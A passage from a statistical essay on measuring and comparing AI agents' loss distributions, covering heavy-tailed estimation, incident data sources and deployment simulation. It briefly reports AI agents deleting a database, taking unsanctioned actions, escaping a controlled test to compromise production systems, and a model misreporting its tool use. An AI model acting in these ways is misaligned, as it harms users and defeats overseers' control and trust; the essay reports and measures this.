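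The argument also works for figures other than $10 billion, because making the extra loss rarer and larger can raise the mean to any level while making the records even harder to distinguish. A method with at least 95% coverage for every possible distribution must therefore give B an infinite upper limit at least 95% of the time. Müller notes that assuming all moments exist, which would exclude power laws, does not avoid this problem.

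The theorem does not rule out a lower confidence limit. An analyst can use the loss record to show that a model's expected loss per task is at least some amount, because an unseen catastrophe could only raise it. The analyst can also set an upper limit if they know a ceiling on losses or assume something about the shape of the tail. The methods below differ mainly in which assumption they make, and the loss record alone cannot prove that any of these assumptions holds beyond the largest recorded loss.

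### Subsampling

Romano and Wolf assume that the tail is close enough to a power law for the stable law to apply, but the analyst does not need to know α. Their preferred version uses the t-statistic, which is the error of the average divided by its estimated standard error. The analyst calculates it for many small subsets of the record, treating the full record's average as the true mean, and uses the resulting distribution to set the interval. This works in large samples because, for each α between 1 and 2, the t-statistic approaches a fixed distribution, though not a bell curve.

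The subsets have to be large, but small relative to the record. If they are too large, every subset's average is close to the full average and the interval becomes too narrow. Romano and Wolf try a range of sizes and choose the size near which the interval's endpoints change least.

The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean in their simulations. Each figure comes from 1,000 samples of 100 Pareto losses. The last column is for a version that subsamples the average itself and estimates α to get the rate of convergence.

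| α | Usual interval | Subsampled t-statistic | Subsampled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 80% | 92% | 86% |
| 1.7 | 75% | 91% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 68% | 88% | 83% |
| 1.3 | 52% | 82% | 72% |
| 1.1 | 24% | 61% | 27% |

For model B, subsampling the t-statistic reduces the failure rate from 32% to 12%. Model A falls between the last two rows, where even the best method misses the true mean roughly 20–40% of the time. When Romano and Wolf simulated symmetric data with equally heavy tails, the usual interval contained the true mean in 92–98% of samples. The intervals therefore fail mainly because losses are one-sided as well as heavy-tailed. Romano and Wolf conclude that heavy-tailed data need far larger samples than data with a finite variance.

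According to *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, subsampling also gives much wider intervals than the ordinary bootstrap, because its intervals don't depend on the largest values in the particular sample. For A and B, some of that extra width is necessary, since the bootstrap's narrower intervals are not valid.

### T-tests on group averages

The earlier method of running a t-test on group estimates of α also works for average losses. Ibragimov and Müller developed it for a single sample in 2010 and for two samples in 2016. The group averages can have infinite variance, but their distributions must be symmetric around the true mean.

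When losses are one-sided and α is below 2, the group averages are not symmetric about the true mean. For model A, each group average falls below the true mean about 83% of the time, so all four averages in a four-group test do so in about 48% of records. The averages can then lie close together around a value that is too low.

Comparing two models is easier, because if both have the same loss distribution and the groups are the same size, the skewness cancels in the differences between group averages. Ibragimov and colleagues showed the contrast in simulations, although they tested inequality measures instead of means. The figures here are for the Theil index, which is very sensitive to the largest values. For 200 values with a tail index of 2.9, a nominal 5% test of a single sample rejected the true value 18% of the time with four groups and 46% with sixteen. When two samples of 200 came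 from that distribution, the test found a false difference in only 1.5% of pairs with four groups and 3.1% with sixteen. Even with a heavier tail, at an index of 1.4, the false-positive rate stayed below 5%, compared with 22% for the conventional test.

The problem partly returns when the tails differ. When two distributions had the same Theil index but tail indices of 4.76 and 2.9, the test found a false difference in 13.6% of pairs with sixteen groups and 4.0% with four. Using fewer groups therefore reduces false differences, but it also reduces power. For tail indices of 2.2 and 1.4, where the inequality did differ, power was 28% with four groups and 48% with sixteen.

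Power also depends on which sample is larger. With sixteen groups and the same two tail indices, power was 70% when the heavier-tailed sample had 400 values and the other had 200, but 12% when the sizes were reversed. For indices of 2.2 and 1.8, power was 1.3% when the heavier-tailed sample was smaller, below the test's false-positive rate of about 4%. A smaller sample from a heavier tail usually lacks the large values that would reveal the difference. If averages behave similarly, this test is least useful for a newly released model whose tail has become heavier.

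### Müller's test with a modelled tail

By default, Müller's test sets aside the eight largest and eight smallest values, models each group with extreme value theory, and treats the average of the rest as following a bell curve. It also uses the tail model to calculate how far that average should fall below the true mean. Wide gaps between the largest values make the interval wider, even if the largest value is not extreme.

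The method needs at least 50 independent observations and a finite variance, so it does not cover A or B, but it would suit a deployment whose α is a little above 2. The table shows how often nominal 5% tests rejected the true mean. In the mixture, 95% of values come from a narrow bell curve and 5% from a lognormal.

| Sample size | Pareto with α = 2.5, t-test | Pareto with α = 2.5, Müller's test | Mixture, t-test | Mixture, Müller's test |
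|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6% | 5.2% | 18.8% | 12.2% |
| 100 | 11.5% | 3.6% | 15.4% | 7.9% |
| 500 | 7.9% | 4.1% | 9.6% | 3.2% |

The mixture is the hardest case even though its variance is finite, because a sample of 50 typically includes only two or three values from the lognormal. Agent losses could easily follow a similar mixture if a few incidents come from a different process than the rest.

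Müller also compared the means of two samples, only one of which had a heavy-tailed component. With 50 values in each sample and α = 2.5 for that component, the t-test gave false positives 8.2% of the time and the new test 4.4%. However, with 250 values in each sample, the new test's intervals were 24% longer on average than those of a t-test corrected to have the right error rate. That correction is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the true distribution.

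When losses are grouped by customer, the number of independent observations is the number of customers. If a few customers account for most of the tasks, the customer totals can be heavy-tailed even when individual losses are not. Müller found this in wage data from American cities of very different sizes, where none of the tests he tried kept close to its stated error rate.

### Joining the recorded losses to a fitted tail

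Empirical likelihood also avoids assuming a bell curve. It assigns a weight to each recorded loss, and the confidence interval contains every mean that the losses can produce without very uneven weights. The original version requires a finite variance, but *Empirical-Likelihood-Based Confidence Interval for the Mean with a Heavy-Tailed Distribution* (Peng, 2004) extends it to distributions with α between 1 and 2. The original version's upper limit also cannot exceed the largest recorded loss, because a weighted average is never larger than the largest value in it.

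Going beyond the largest recorded loss requires a model of the tail. Müller describes Peng's work and a 2003 method by Johansson as combining the average of the ordinary values with a tail contribution from a fitted Pareto distribution. For losses, if s is the share of incidents above the threshold, the estimate is

mean severity = (1 − s) × average loss up to u + s × α̂u/(α̂ − 1).

For models A and B with a $1,000 threshold, every incident is in the tail, so only the last term remains. Its relative standard error is about 1/((α − 1)√k), which is 5/√k for A and 2/√k for B. The error now shrinks with the square root of the number of exceedances, so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as much data instead of a million times as much.

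With 100 exceedances, the relative standard error of the estimated mean severity is 50% for A and 20% for B. In about 3% of such records from A, the estimated α is 1 or lower, which makes the estimated mean infinite. With 400 exceedances and an estimated α of 1.2, the 95% interval for mean severity still runs from about $4,100 to almost $13,000. Showing that B has a lower expected loss than A takes about 400 exceedances, or 4 million tasks, per model after accounting for uncertainty in frequency.

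These figures depend on the power law holding for losses far larger than any on record. The lognormal losses described earlier also have an estimated α of about 1.2 above $1,000, but the fitted tail gives them a mean severity of about $5,900 when the true mean is about $3,500. More data at the same threshold would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Müller objects more generally that samples of 50 or 100 contain only a few values from the tail, so methods that rely on estimating it accurately can give misleading results.

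### Capped expected loss

A cap removes the need to know the tail above it. If every loss above a limit L counts as L, then for a Pareto distribution

capped mean severity = u + u/(α − 1) × [1 − (u/L)^(α − 1)].

With a limit of $1 million, this is about $4,740 for A and $2,940 for B, so the capped expected loss is $0.47 per task for A and $0.29 for B.

Capped losses always have a finite variance, so the standard sample-size formula applies:

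tasks per model = 6.18 × (V_A + V_B)/D²,

where V is the variance of the capped loss per task and D is the difference in capped expected loss. Because incidents are rare, V is almost exactly the frequency times the average squared loss, or about 62,600 for A and 12,300 for B in squared dollars. D is $0.181, which gives about 14 million tasks per model. The next table repeats the calculation for other limits.

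| Limit per loss | Capped mean severity, A | Capped mean severity, B | Share of A's expected loss that counts | Tasks per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $2,850 | $2,370 | 47% | 6.5 million |
| $100,000 | $4,010 | $2,800 | 67% | 5.7 million |
| $1 million | $4,740 | $2,940 | 79% | 14 million |
| $10 million | $5,210 | $2,980 | 87% | 54 million |

A very low limit hides much of the difference between the models, and a high one includes rare losses that make the average noisy. For these two models, the comparison is easiest with a limit in the tens of thousands of dollars. But an analyst who picks the limit for that reason learns how the models compare on moderate losses, which may not be the losses the firm is worried about.

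The 14 million is approximate, because the average is still somewhat skewed at that sample size. Model A would have no loss above $1 million in about 70% of trials that long. After such a trial, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate of these losses at one per 4.7 million tasks. Losses at that rate would add $0.21 to the capped expected loss, which is more than the difference between A and B. Reducing the $0.21 to $0.05 would take 60 million tasks. *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) studies intervals for bounded data that keep their promised coverage for every distribution and sample size. An analyst who wants that guarantee will probably need more tasks than the bell-curve formula suggests.

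Capping losses at $1 million removes 21% of A's expected loss but only 2% of B's, so it makes A, the heavier-tailed model, look relatively better. A's expected loss is twice B's without the cap and 1.6 times B's with it. The capped figure is the right one for an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 million per incident, but it leaves out most of the damage to a customer who bears the rest of a $50 million loss.

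The lower end of a capped interval is useful even to readers who care about uncapped loss, because uncapped expected loss can't be smaller than capped expected loss. If a record shows that a model's expected loss is at least $0.40 per task with the cap, it is also at least $0.40 without the cap. Bahadur and Savage's result does not rule out this lower bound, which requires no assumption about losses above $1 million.

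### Cheaper models with heavier tails, and the reverse

Even a precise estimate of expected loss would not show which model has the lighter tail. The table shows an upgrade in each direction. C and D are new hypothetical models, again with exact Pareto losses above $1,000.

| Upgrade | Incidents per 100,000 tasks | α | Expected loss per task | One loss above $1 million per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
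| From B | 10 | 1.5 | $0.30 | 316 million tasks |
| to C | 2 | 1.2 | $0.12 | 199 million tasks |
| From A | 10 | 1.2 | $0.60 | 40 million tasks |
| to D | 30 | 1.5 | $0.90 | 105 million tasks |

Replacing B with C cuts expected loss by 60% because C causes far fewer incidents. But C's tail is heavier, and losses above about $214,000 become more common, with those above $10 million about three times as common. A firm that can absorb any single loss should prefer C, though a firm that would go bankrupt from a $10 million loss might reasonably keep B.

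D has a lighter tail than A and fewer million-dollar losses, but its expected loss per task is 50% higher. It causes three times as many incidents, and losses are more common at every size up to about $39,000. Upgrading from A to D would lower expected costs for an insurer that covers only the part of each loss above $1 million, but raise them for the firm that pays for the ordinary incidents.

Differences in expected loss and in tail weight also take different numbers of tasks to detect. With losses capped at $1 million, showing that C has a lower expected loss than B takes about 4 million tasks per model, but showing that C has a heavier tail takes about 7.5 million. The test of α can detect that D has a lighter tail than A after about 1.7 million tasks per model, but showing that D has a higher capped expected loss takes about 3.7 million. In both cases, a firm that stops at the first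 significant result sees only the improvement.

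## What incident records miss, and what else changes between models

The sample sizes so far assume that the list of each model's tasks and losses is complete and that only the model changed. Public data on agents fall well short of these assumptions, and a firm's private records can have the same faults.

To compare two models, an analyst needs to know how many tasks each one ran, which model ran each task, and what rule determines which incidents are recorded. Estimating α also requires losses measured in dollars or another unit with no upper limit.

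### What data on agents exist

AgentRisk (2026), a public collection of agent failures, had 18 entries in March 2026 and rated 14 of them critical. Only three entries list a dollar loss above zero: $250,000, $47,316 and $812. In the $250,000 case, an agent sent that amount when its user wanted to pay $4. The references for that entry are general resources on AI incidents and agent security, and none of them describes the case itself.

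A loss of $0 in this collection often seems to mean that nobody estimated the loss. AgentRisk lists $0 for a 13-hour outage of Amazon's cloud service and for the exposure of 483,126 patients' records. The ratings can't replace dollar amounts, because "critical" covers both the $250,000 payment and a laboratory test with no real victims. Several other entries describe security flaws that researchers demonstrated themselves. Each entry names a platform, such as Replit, but the collection has no field for the model and no count of tasks.

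An incident tracker from MIT covers far more cases. It uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public archive, by cause, type of risk and severity in 13 categories of harm. The model's labels match those of human experts about as well as two experts' labels match each other. But people submit the reports voluntarily, and about half concern systems that generate images, video or voices.

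The proportion of incidents in the tracker due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, but this does not by itself show that models improved. The share would halve if the number of such incidents stayed the same while other reports, such as fraud with cloned voices, doubled the total.

Counts from security vendors are useful mainly as leads to individual cases. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the data-security company Cyera reviewed more than 7,200 public reports and verified 344 cases from September 2023 to May 2026, 188 of which involved no outside attacker. Dividing 188 by 7,200 gives a share of reports, not the rate at which agents fail.

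Surveys instead give rates per company. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 65% of organizations had at least one agent-related incident within a year (Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*). The survey took place in January 2026, and 35% of the organizations with incidents reported financial losses (The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*). A later survey of 600 security chiefs found that agents or other autonomous systems were linked to an incident at 95% of companies (Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026)).

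The two surveys asked different people about different kinds of incident, so the rise from 65% to 95% may not reflect a real change. Even a real rise could happen without a worse model, if companies gave their agents about three times as much work. If every company's agents caused an average of one incident per 10,000 tasks, a company would have a 65% chance of at least one incident after 10,500 tasks and a 95% chance after 30,000.

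Many companies could not supply a task count. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 82% of respondents had found previously unknown agents on their networks. A company's count omits the tasks those agents ran, but its incident records may still include the damage they caused.

Developers have much better data on usage. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a Claude model to classify 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls, the individual actions agents take through the company's programming interface. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, though the classifier tended to overestimate human involvement.

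The 0.8% is about 8,000 irreversible actions, but an irreversible action does not necessarily cause a loss. Anthropic could not link the calls into sessions, so the sample does not show how many tasks they belonged to, and long tasks with many calls are overrepresented. Anthropic also could not tell real work from tests, and many of the riskiest calls were probably tests.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 whole sessions, but it measures whether the work succeeded, not how much any damage cost.

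Laboratory tests can record every failure. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. In the part of the study on damage, each model played an airline's customer-service agent in 26 simulated tasks and repeated each one five times.

| Source | Number of tasks | Size of loss | Model | Cases included |
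|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRisk | None | Dollars for 3 of 18 | Platform only | Selected public cases |
| MIT tracker | None | Severity scale | Not among its categories | Voluntary reports |
| Company surveys | None | No amounts | None | Whatever respondents know of |
| Anthropic, tool calls | Calls, not tasks | None | Claude, versions pooled | Random sample |
| Anthropic, coding sessions | About 400,000 sessions | None | Claude, versions pooled | Interactive sessions only |
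| Rabanser and colleagues | 26 tasks, five runs each | Three grades | 15 named models | Every run |

None of these sources has all four things. A developer could fill most of the gaps by publishing, for each model, how many sessions it monitored and how many incidents it found at each severity level. The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues illustrates why those levels would need dollar boundaries.

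### Why severity grades hide the tail

In that study, a language model reads the transcript of each run and scores any errors from 0 to 10. Scores up to 5.5 count as low severity, scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, and anything higher as high. The three grades have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and a run with several violations takes the weight of its worst one. The safety score is then

1 − (probability of a violation × average weight of a violation).

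This has the same structure as expected loss per task. The newest models violated the rules much less often than older ones, and most violations had low or medium severity. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

High-severity violations were rare, but 130 runs per model are too few to show how rare. By the rule of three, a model with no such violations could still have a rate as high as 2.3%. If the five runs of a task always ended the same way, the sample would amount to 26 independent runs, and the rate could be as high as about 11%.

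Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because they regard violations as a tail phenomenon. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look good in an average. Their concern is justified, but their separate safety score is also an average. It would give that agent 0.99, the same score as an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of its runs.

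The scale's upper limit causes this problem. A violation can count for at most four times as much as a minor one, so a wiped database counts no more than four small billing errors. α describes how quickly losses become rarer as they grow without limit, and a scale that stops at 1 cannot measure this.

If incidents between $1,000 and $10,000 count as low, those up to $100,000 as medium, and those above $100,000 as high, the average weight is 0.268 for model A and 0.258 for model B. A's average weight is only 4% higher, although its mean severity is twice B's. It would still be 0.268 if every loss of A's above $100,000 were a thousand times larger.

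Counts in each grade are more useful than the average weight if the boundaries between grades are fixed dollar amounts. Under a power law, the logarithm of the share of incidents above a boundary is proportional to α. The shares above $10,000 are 6.3% for A and 3.2% for B, and the ratio of their logarithms is 1.25, which is the true ratio of the tail indices. An analyst could calculate this ratio without knowing where the boundary was. But the boundary would have to be the same dollar amount for both models, which isn't guaranteed when a judge grades each case in context, as this one does. The analyst also couldn't tell from the grades whether the power law continued above the top boundary.

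### Selective reporting

Dollar amounts do not help much if the record contains mainly the losses that someone thought worth reporting. The two losses above $1,000 in AgentRisk give an α̂ of 0.21, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.59. An α below 1 would imply that agents' losses have an infinite mean, but the estimate is probably this low because losses of a few thousand dollars rarely make it into a public collection.

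The size of this bias is easy to work out when reporting also follows a power law. Above the threshold, the density of all losses is proportional to x^(−α−1). Suppose a loss of size x has a probability of c·x^β of getting into the record. The density of recorded losses is then proportional to

x^(−α−1) × x^β = x^(−(α−β)−1),

which is again an exact power law, with a tail index of α − β. If the true index were 1.2, recording chances roughly in proportion to the size of the loss (β = 1) would produce an index of about 0.2, close to the estimate from the public collection.

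Much milder selection can produce a difference as large as the one between models A and B. When β is 0.3, each tenfold increase in a loss doubles its chance of being recorded. Suppose two models both have a true index of 1.5, and the analyst collects the older model's incidents from press reports with β = 0.3 but has complete internal logs for the newer one. The recorded losses then have an index of 1.2 for the older model and 1.5 for the newer one, so the newer model appears to have a lighter tail.

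The F test has an 80% chance of finding this nonexistent improvement with 250 recorded incidents from each model, and a 97% chance with 500. The recorded losses do follow a power law, so they would also pass any test for one. If the press reported 10% of losses at $1,000, it would report every loss only from about $2.2 million upward, and the recorded losses would follow the true index only in that range.

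Selection can also work in the other direction. A company might settle its largest claims confidentially and write openly about its small mistakes. If the chance of a loss being recorded halves with each tenfold increase in its size, a true tail index of 1.2 would be estimated as about 1.5. A newer model could then seem to have a lighter tail only because its owner had become more secretive about large losses.

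Selection that is identical for both models only partly cancels out. With β = 0.3 for both, A's index appears as 0.9 and B's as 1.2. The difference is still 0.3, but the ratio rises from 1.25 to 1.33, and A appears to have an infinite mean. Trout and colleagues' evidence that agents' largest losses are growing relies heavily on lawsuits, which are surely more likely when losses are large, so it may be distorted in the same way.

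No number of recorded losses can separate α from β, because the record depends only on the difference between them. The analyst has to find incidents independently, such as through refunds, insurance claims or a full audit of some tasks, and check what proportion of incidents of each size the record contains. In the press example, detecting a β of 0.3 would take about 550 independently found incidents. At one incident per 10,000 tasks, finding that many would mean auditing about 5.5 million randomly chosen tasks. A complete list of 550 incidents could also be used to estimate α directly, without the press reports.

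### When one fault causes many incidents

When incidents are clustered, even a complete record gives less information than the same number of independent incidents would. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which also works for the Pareto estimator.

Suppose incidents come in groups of m, with one underlying fault per group. Let σ² be the variance of ln(X/u), and let ρ be the correlation between the logarithms of two losses in the same group. The sum of a group's logarithms has a variance of

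mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the losses were independent, the variance would be mσ². Grouping multiplies it by the factor in brackets, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect, and the number of incidents needed rises by the same factor. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so distinguishing the tails of A and B takes 550 incidents per model instead of 250. If the two tails were equally heavy, an analyst who ignored the grouping and ran the ordinary 5% test would still find a lighter tail about 13% of the time.

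When groups vary in size, the largest ones add most to the design effect. Suppose 50 of 100 incidents have separate causes and one fault produces the other 50. There are about two incidents per cause, but the formula uses the average group size taken over incidents, which is 25.5. With a correlation of 0.2 within groups, the design effect is 5.9, so the 100 incidents provide only about as much information as 17 independent ones.

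Grouping affects counts more than it affects estimates of α. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 finding 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, all of them in 10 of those runs. If the actions had occurred independently, they would have affected about 18 runs. The estimated share of runs that go wrong is therefore 10 in 122, or 8%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 15%.

Groups can also be very large. Help Net Security reports that in July 2026, agents broke out of a controlled test and compromised production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, counted about 700 agents in the attack. With a correlation (ρ) of just 0.01, 700 incidents from one event would count as about 88 independent ones. At 0.1 they would count as about 10, and adding more agents would barely raise that number because it cannot exceed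 1/ρ.

The analyst also has to decide whether such an event is one loss or 700. Suppose a single fault makes 100 tasks lose $1,000 each. Counting by task gives 100 incidents at the bottom of the scale, which make the tail look lighter, while counting by cause gives one loss of $100,000. The count by cause matters more to an insurer that pays for all of them at once. A newer model could have a lighter tail by task but a heavier one by cause if more copies of it shared the same tools and made the same mistake at the same time.

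### Permissions, oversight and the value of the work

A difference between the two models' losses could come from how people use them, even if the analyst has a complete record and has dealt with the grouping.

When a Cursor agent deleted PocketOS's database, the cloud provider, Railway, made deletions through its API immediate and permanent, although deletions through its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports that Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. The same mistake today would probably cause a few hours of inconvenience. If PocketOS had switched to a newer model in the same month as Railway's change, that model would have seemed safer even if it were no more careful.

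Controls like this can change α as well as the number of incidents. Customers are more likely to notice a missing database within 48 hours than a missing small table. Suppose the chance that nobody reverses a loss in time is 100% at $1,000 and halves with each tenfold increase in size. By the same calculation as for selective reporting, model A's index rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and the number of incidents above $1,000 falls by 20%. Unlike selective reporting, the delay really does reduce losses and make the tail lighter, but the improvement comes from the cloud provider and would disappear if the agent moved to a provider without the delay.

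Human oversight also changes between models. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. New users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. A newer model that is used for harder work by more experienced users will therefore tend to operate with fewer checks, and could cause larger losses for that reason alone.

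The work itself has changed quickly. In Anthropic's coding sessions, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. Operating software, which includes deploying and configuring live systems, rose from 14% to 21%. The estimated value of a typical task, based on what similar work costs on a freelance marketplace, rose by about 25%. (Anthropic describes these prices as coarse and uses them mainly for comparisons over time.)

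If losses grew in line with the value of the work, every loss would be 25% larger. The chance of exceeding a fixed threshold x would become

P(1.25X > x) = P(X > x/1.25) = 1.25^α × P(X > x).

With α = 1.2, incidents above the threshold would rise by 31% with no change in the model. As in the earlier example of halved losses, only the apparent frequency would change, so the newer model would seem to fail more often. A comparison of about 150 incidents from the older period with 200 from the newer one would have an 80% chance of producing that false result. For the same reason, a newer model that caused 24% fewer incidents at every size would appear no better than the old one.

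It is uncertain whether losses grow in line with task value. The freelance price measures what the work is worth when it goes well, but potential damage depends more on what the agent has permission to change. A more valuable analysis may therefore carry no more risk, and even a routine cleanup job can delete a database.

A change in the mix of tasks affects the largest losses most. Suppose incidents are equally frequent in all kinds of work, but losses from operating software have model A's tail and losses from all other work have model B's. If operating software grows from 14% to 21% of the work, losses above $1 million become 25% more common, but the estimate of α from all incidents above $1,000 only falls from 1.45 to 1.43. An analyst would need a huge number of incidents to detect that fall.

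### The age of a loss

Estimates of a loss also change over time. The estimated loss at PocketOS shrank when the data was recovered, but legal costs usually raise the estimate. Air Canada's chatbot gave false advice in November 2022, and in February 2024 a tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812. A record of settled losses would have omitted the case for those 15 months.

The newer model's incidents are always more recent, which biases the comparison if estimates of large losses grow proportionally more over time than estimates of small ones. Suppose a loss first estimated at r times the threshold ends up at r^1.25 times the threshold. With a $1,000 threshold, a first estimate of $10,000 becomes about $17,800, and $100,000 becomes about $316,000. Raising every ratio to the power 1.25 divides α by 1.25, so first estimates with an α of 1.5 become final losses with an α of 1.2. If an analyst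 compared the older model's final losses with the newer model's first estimates, two identical models would look exactly like A and B.

### Random assignment and other remedies

The most reliable way to separate the model's effect from that of its surroundings is to run both models over the same period and randomly assign each task to one of them. Neither model then gets systematically harder work, looser permissions or more experienced users. If Railway changes its rules halfway through, the change affects both. Replaying old tasks with a new model also keeps the tasks the same, but it runs them in a copy of the environment instead of the real one.

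Random assignment does not reduce the number of incidents a comparison needs, so distinguishing the tails of A and B still takes 2.5 million tasks per model. If B is better, each task assigned to A costs an extra $0.30 on average, and the trial's expected avoidable losses are about $750,000. A firm that already suspects B is better may not want to pay that.

Random assignment can also split the few very dangerous tasks unevenly between the models. If only 20 tasks in a trial could cause a million-dollar loss, there is about a 12% chance that one of the two models gets 14 or more of them. Randomizing separately within each permission level makes this less likely, provided the firm can identify the dangerous tasks beforehand.

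A firm can randomly assign either individual tasks or whole customers to the models. Assigning tasks splits each customer's work between the models, so most of what is peculiar to that customer cancels out in the comparison. But the models then share the customer's systems, and damage done by one may affect the other. Assigning whole customers avoids this but makes the design effect larger, because all of a customer's incidents then count toward one model. In either case, the analyst should count a loss against the model that first received the task, even if someone later handed the work to the other model. Otherwise, a model would look safer than it is if users gave up on it whenever a task became difficult. It also helps if the people who approve actions don't know which model proposed them, since they may check a new model more carefully.

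When random assignment is impossible, the analyst can stratify, which means comparing the models within groups of similar tasks and then combining the results. Suppose a newer model causes 20% fewer incidents in every kind of work, and operating software causes ten times as many incidents per task as other work. If operating software grows from 14% to 21% of the work, as it did in the coding sessions, the newer model's overall incident rate is 2% higher than the older one's. Comparing the models separately on operating software and on other work recovers the 20% reduction.

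Stratification makes the comparison less precise when the two models did different work. Suppose each model has 250 incidents from two kinds of task, split 200 and 50 for the older model and 50 and 200 for the newer one. The combined comparison is then only as precise as one with about 160 incidents per model, and its power to distinguish the tails of A and B falls from 80% to about 64%. Stratification also works only for differences that someone recorded, and nobody may have recorded, for example, that the newer model's users had stopped reading its requests for approval.

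Keeping permissions and controls fixed during the comparison removes one of the largest sources of confusion. But the firm doesn't control all of them, and it would be hard to justify refusing a protection like the 48-hour delay just to get cleaner data. When a control changes, the analyst can compare the models separately before and after that date, as long as both were running in both periods. The result still applies only to the permissions the models had during the comparison, because a model that is safe with read-only access might have a much heavier tail when it can delete things.

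For losses that change over time, the analyst can value every incident at the same age, say 90 days after it happened, and leave out incidents that haven't reached that age. Insurers compare claims from different years in much the same way. The two models' records are then comparable but still incomplete, since the Air Canada case would have counted as zero at 90 days. Waiting longer captures more of the legal costs but delays the answer, perhaps until another model has replaced both.

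## Getting more evidence from each task: replay, targeted sampling and risk scores

Randomly assigning live tasks gives a fair comparison of two models, but telling the tails of A and B apart that way takes 2.5 million tasks from each, and customers bear any losses. Offline tests avoid those losses, and some also make failures more frequent or extract information from tasks on which nothing went wrong. Researchers developed most of these methods to study harmful text, so they usually give the probability of a behavior, and turning that into a distribution of dollar losses takes further work.

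### Replaying the same tasks with both models

In a paired replay, both models start from the same recorded context (the user's request and everything before it), and the analyst compares what each does next.

Let p_A and p_B be the two failure rates, and let p_AB be the share of contexts on which both models fail. Count a context as 1 if only A fails, −1 if only B fails, and 0 otherwise. The average over n contexts estimates the difference in failure rates, and its variance is

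[p_A + p_B − 2p_AB − (p_A − p_B)²] / n.

Two separate random samples of n tasks each would give a variance of [p_A + p_B − p_A² − p_B²] / n. For rare failures the squared terms are negligible, so pairing removes a fraction 2p_AB/(p_A + p_B) of the variance. This reduction comes almost entirely from contexts on which both models fail.

The exact test for two counts uses only contexts on which exactly one model failed. If a newer model halves model A's rate of one incident per 10,000 tasks, the test needs the following number of contexts.

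| Share of the newer model's failures that fall on contexts where A also fails | Contexts needed |
|---|---|
| None | 400,000 |
| Half | 270,000 |
| All | 130,000 |

The last row is optimistic, because an agent's output varies from run to run. Suppose 1% of contexts are dangerous, and each model fails on a dangerous context 1% of the time, purely by chance. Each model then fails on one context in 10,000, but both fail on only one in a million. For 99% of A's failures, the other model succeeds on the same context, so pairing gains almost nothing. Pairing helps only when the context largely determines whether a model fails.

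The same is true of α. Suppose A and B have the same number of incidents, a fraction s of them occur in shared contexts, and the logarithms of the two models' losses in those contexts have correlation ρ. Distinguishing the tails then takes about 250 × (1 − sρ) incidents per model instead of 250. That is 188 if s and ρ are both one half, but still about 250 if s is 1%.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

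OpenAI has checked forecasts from replay against what its models did after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled users' messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after each message, and had a candidate model write the next response. Automated graders labeled the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as extremism, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about using a tool. After the model's release, the same graders labeled its responses to real users.

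The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. In 13 cases, the real rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), while OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had caused misbehavior before, got 7 right.

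Those 13 cases all involve disallowed content, the only kind the existing test covers. Across all 20 categories, the simulation got 84% of the large changes right. For disallowed-content changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, it was right in 8 of 14 cases, which is no better than guessing.

Predicting the size of a rate was harder. In 11 of 20 categories, the simulation came closer to GPT-5.4's rate than assuming no change from GPT-5.2 did, but it was no better overall (p = 0.66). Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation came closer in 8. That comparison favors the simulation, because an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on categories chosen because they changed. Before a release, nobody knows which categories those will be.

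The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. GPT-5.2's real rate had been 11.0, so an analyst would have expected the rate to fall by about 85%, but it tripled. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

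OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post announcing the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, evaluators could detect that a newer model fails a tenth as often as the old one, but they would struggle to distinguish a 30% reduction from simulation error, even with unlimited conversations.

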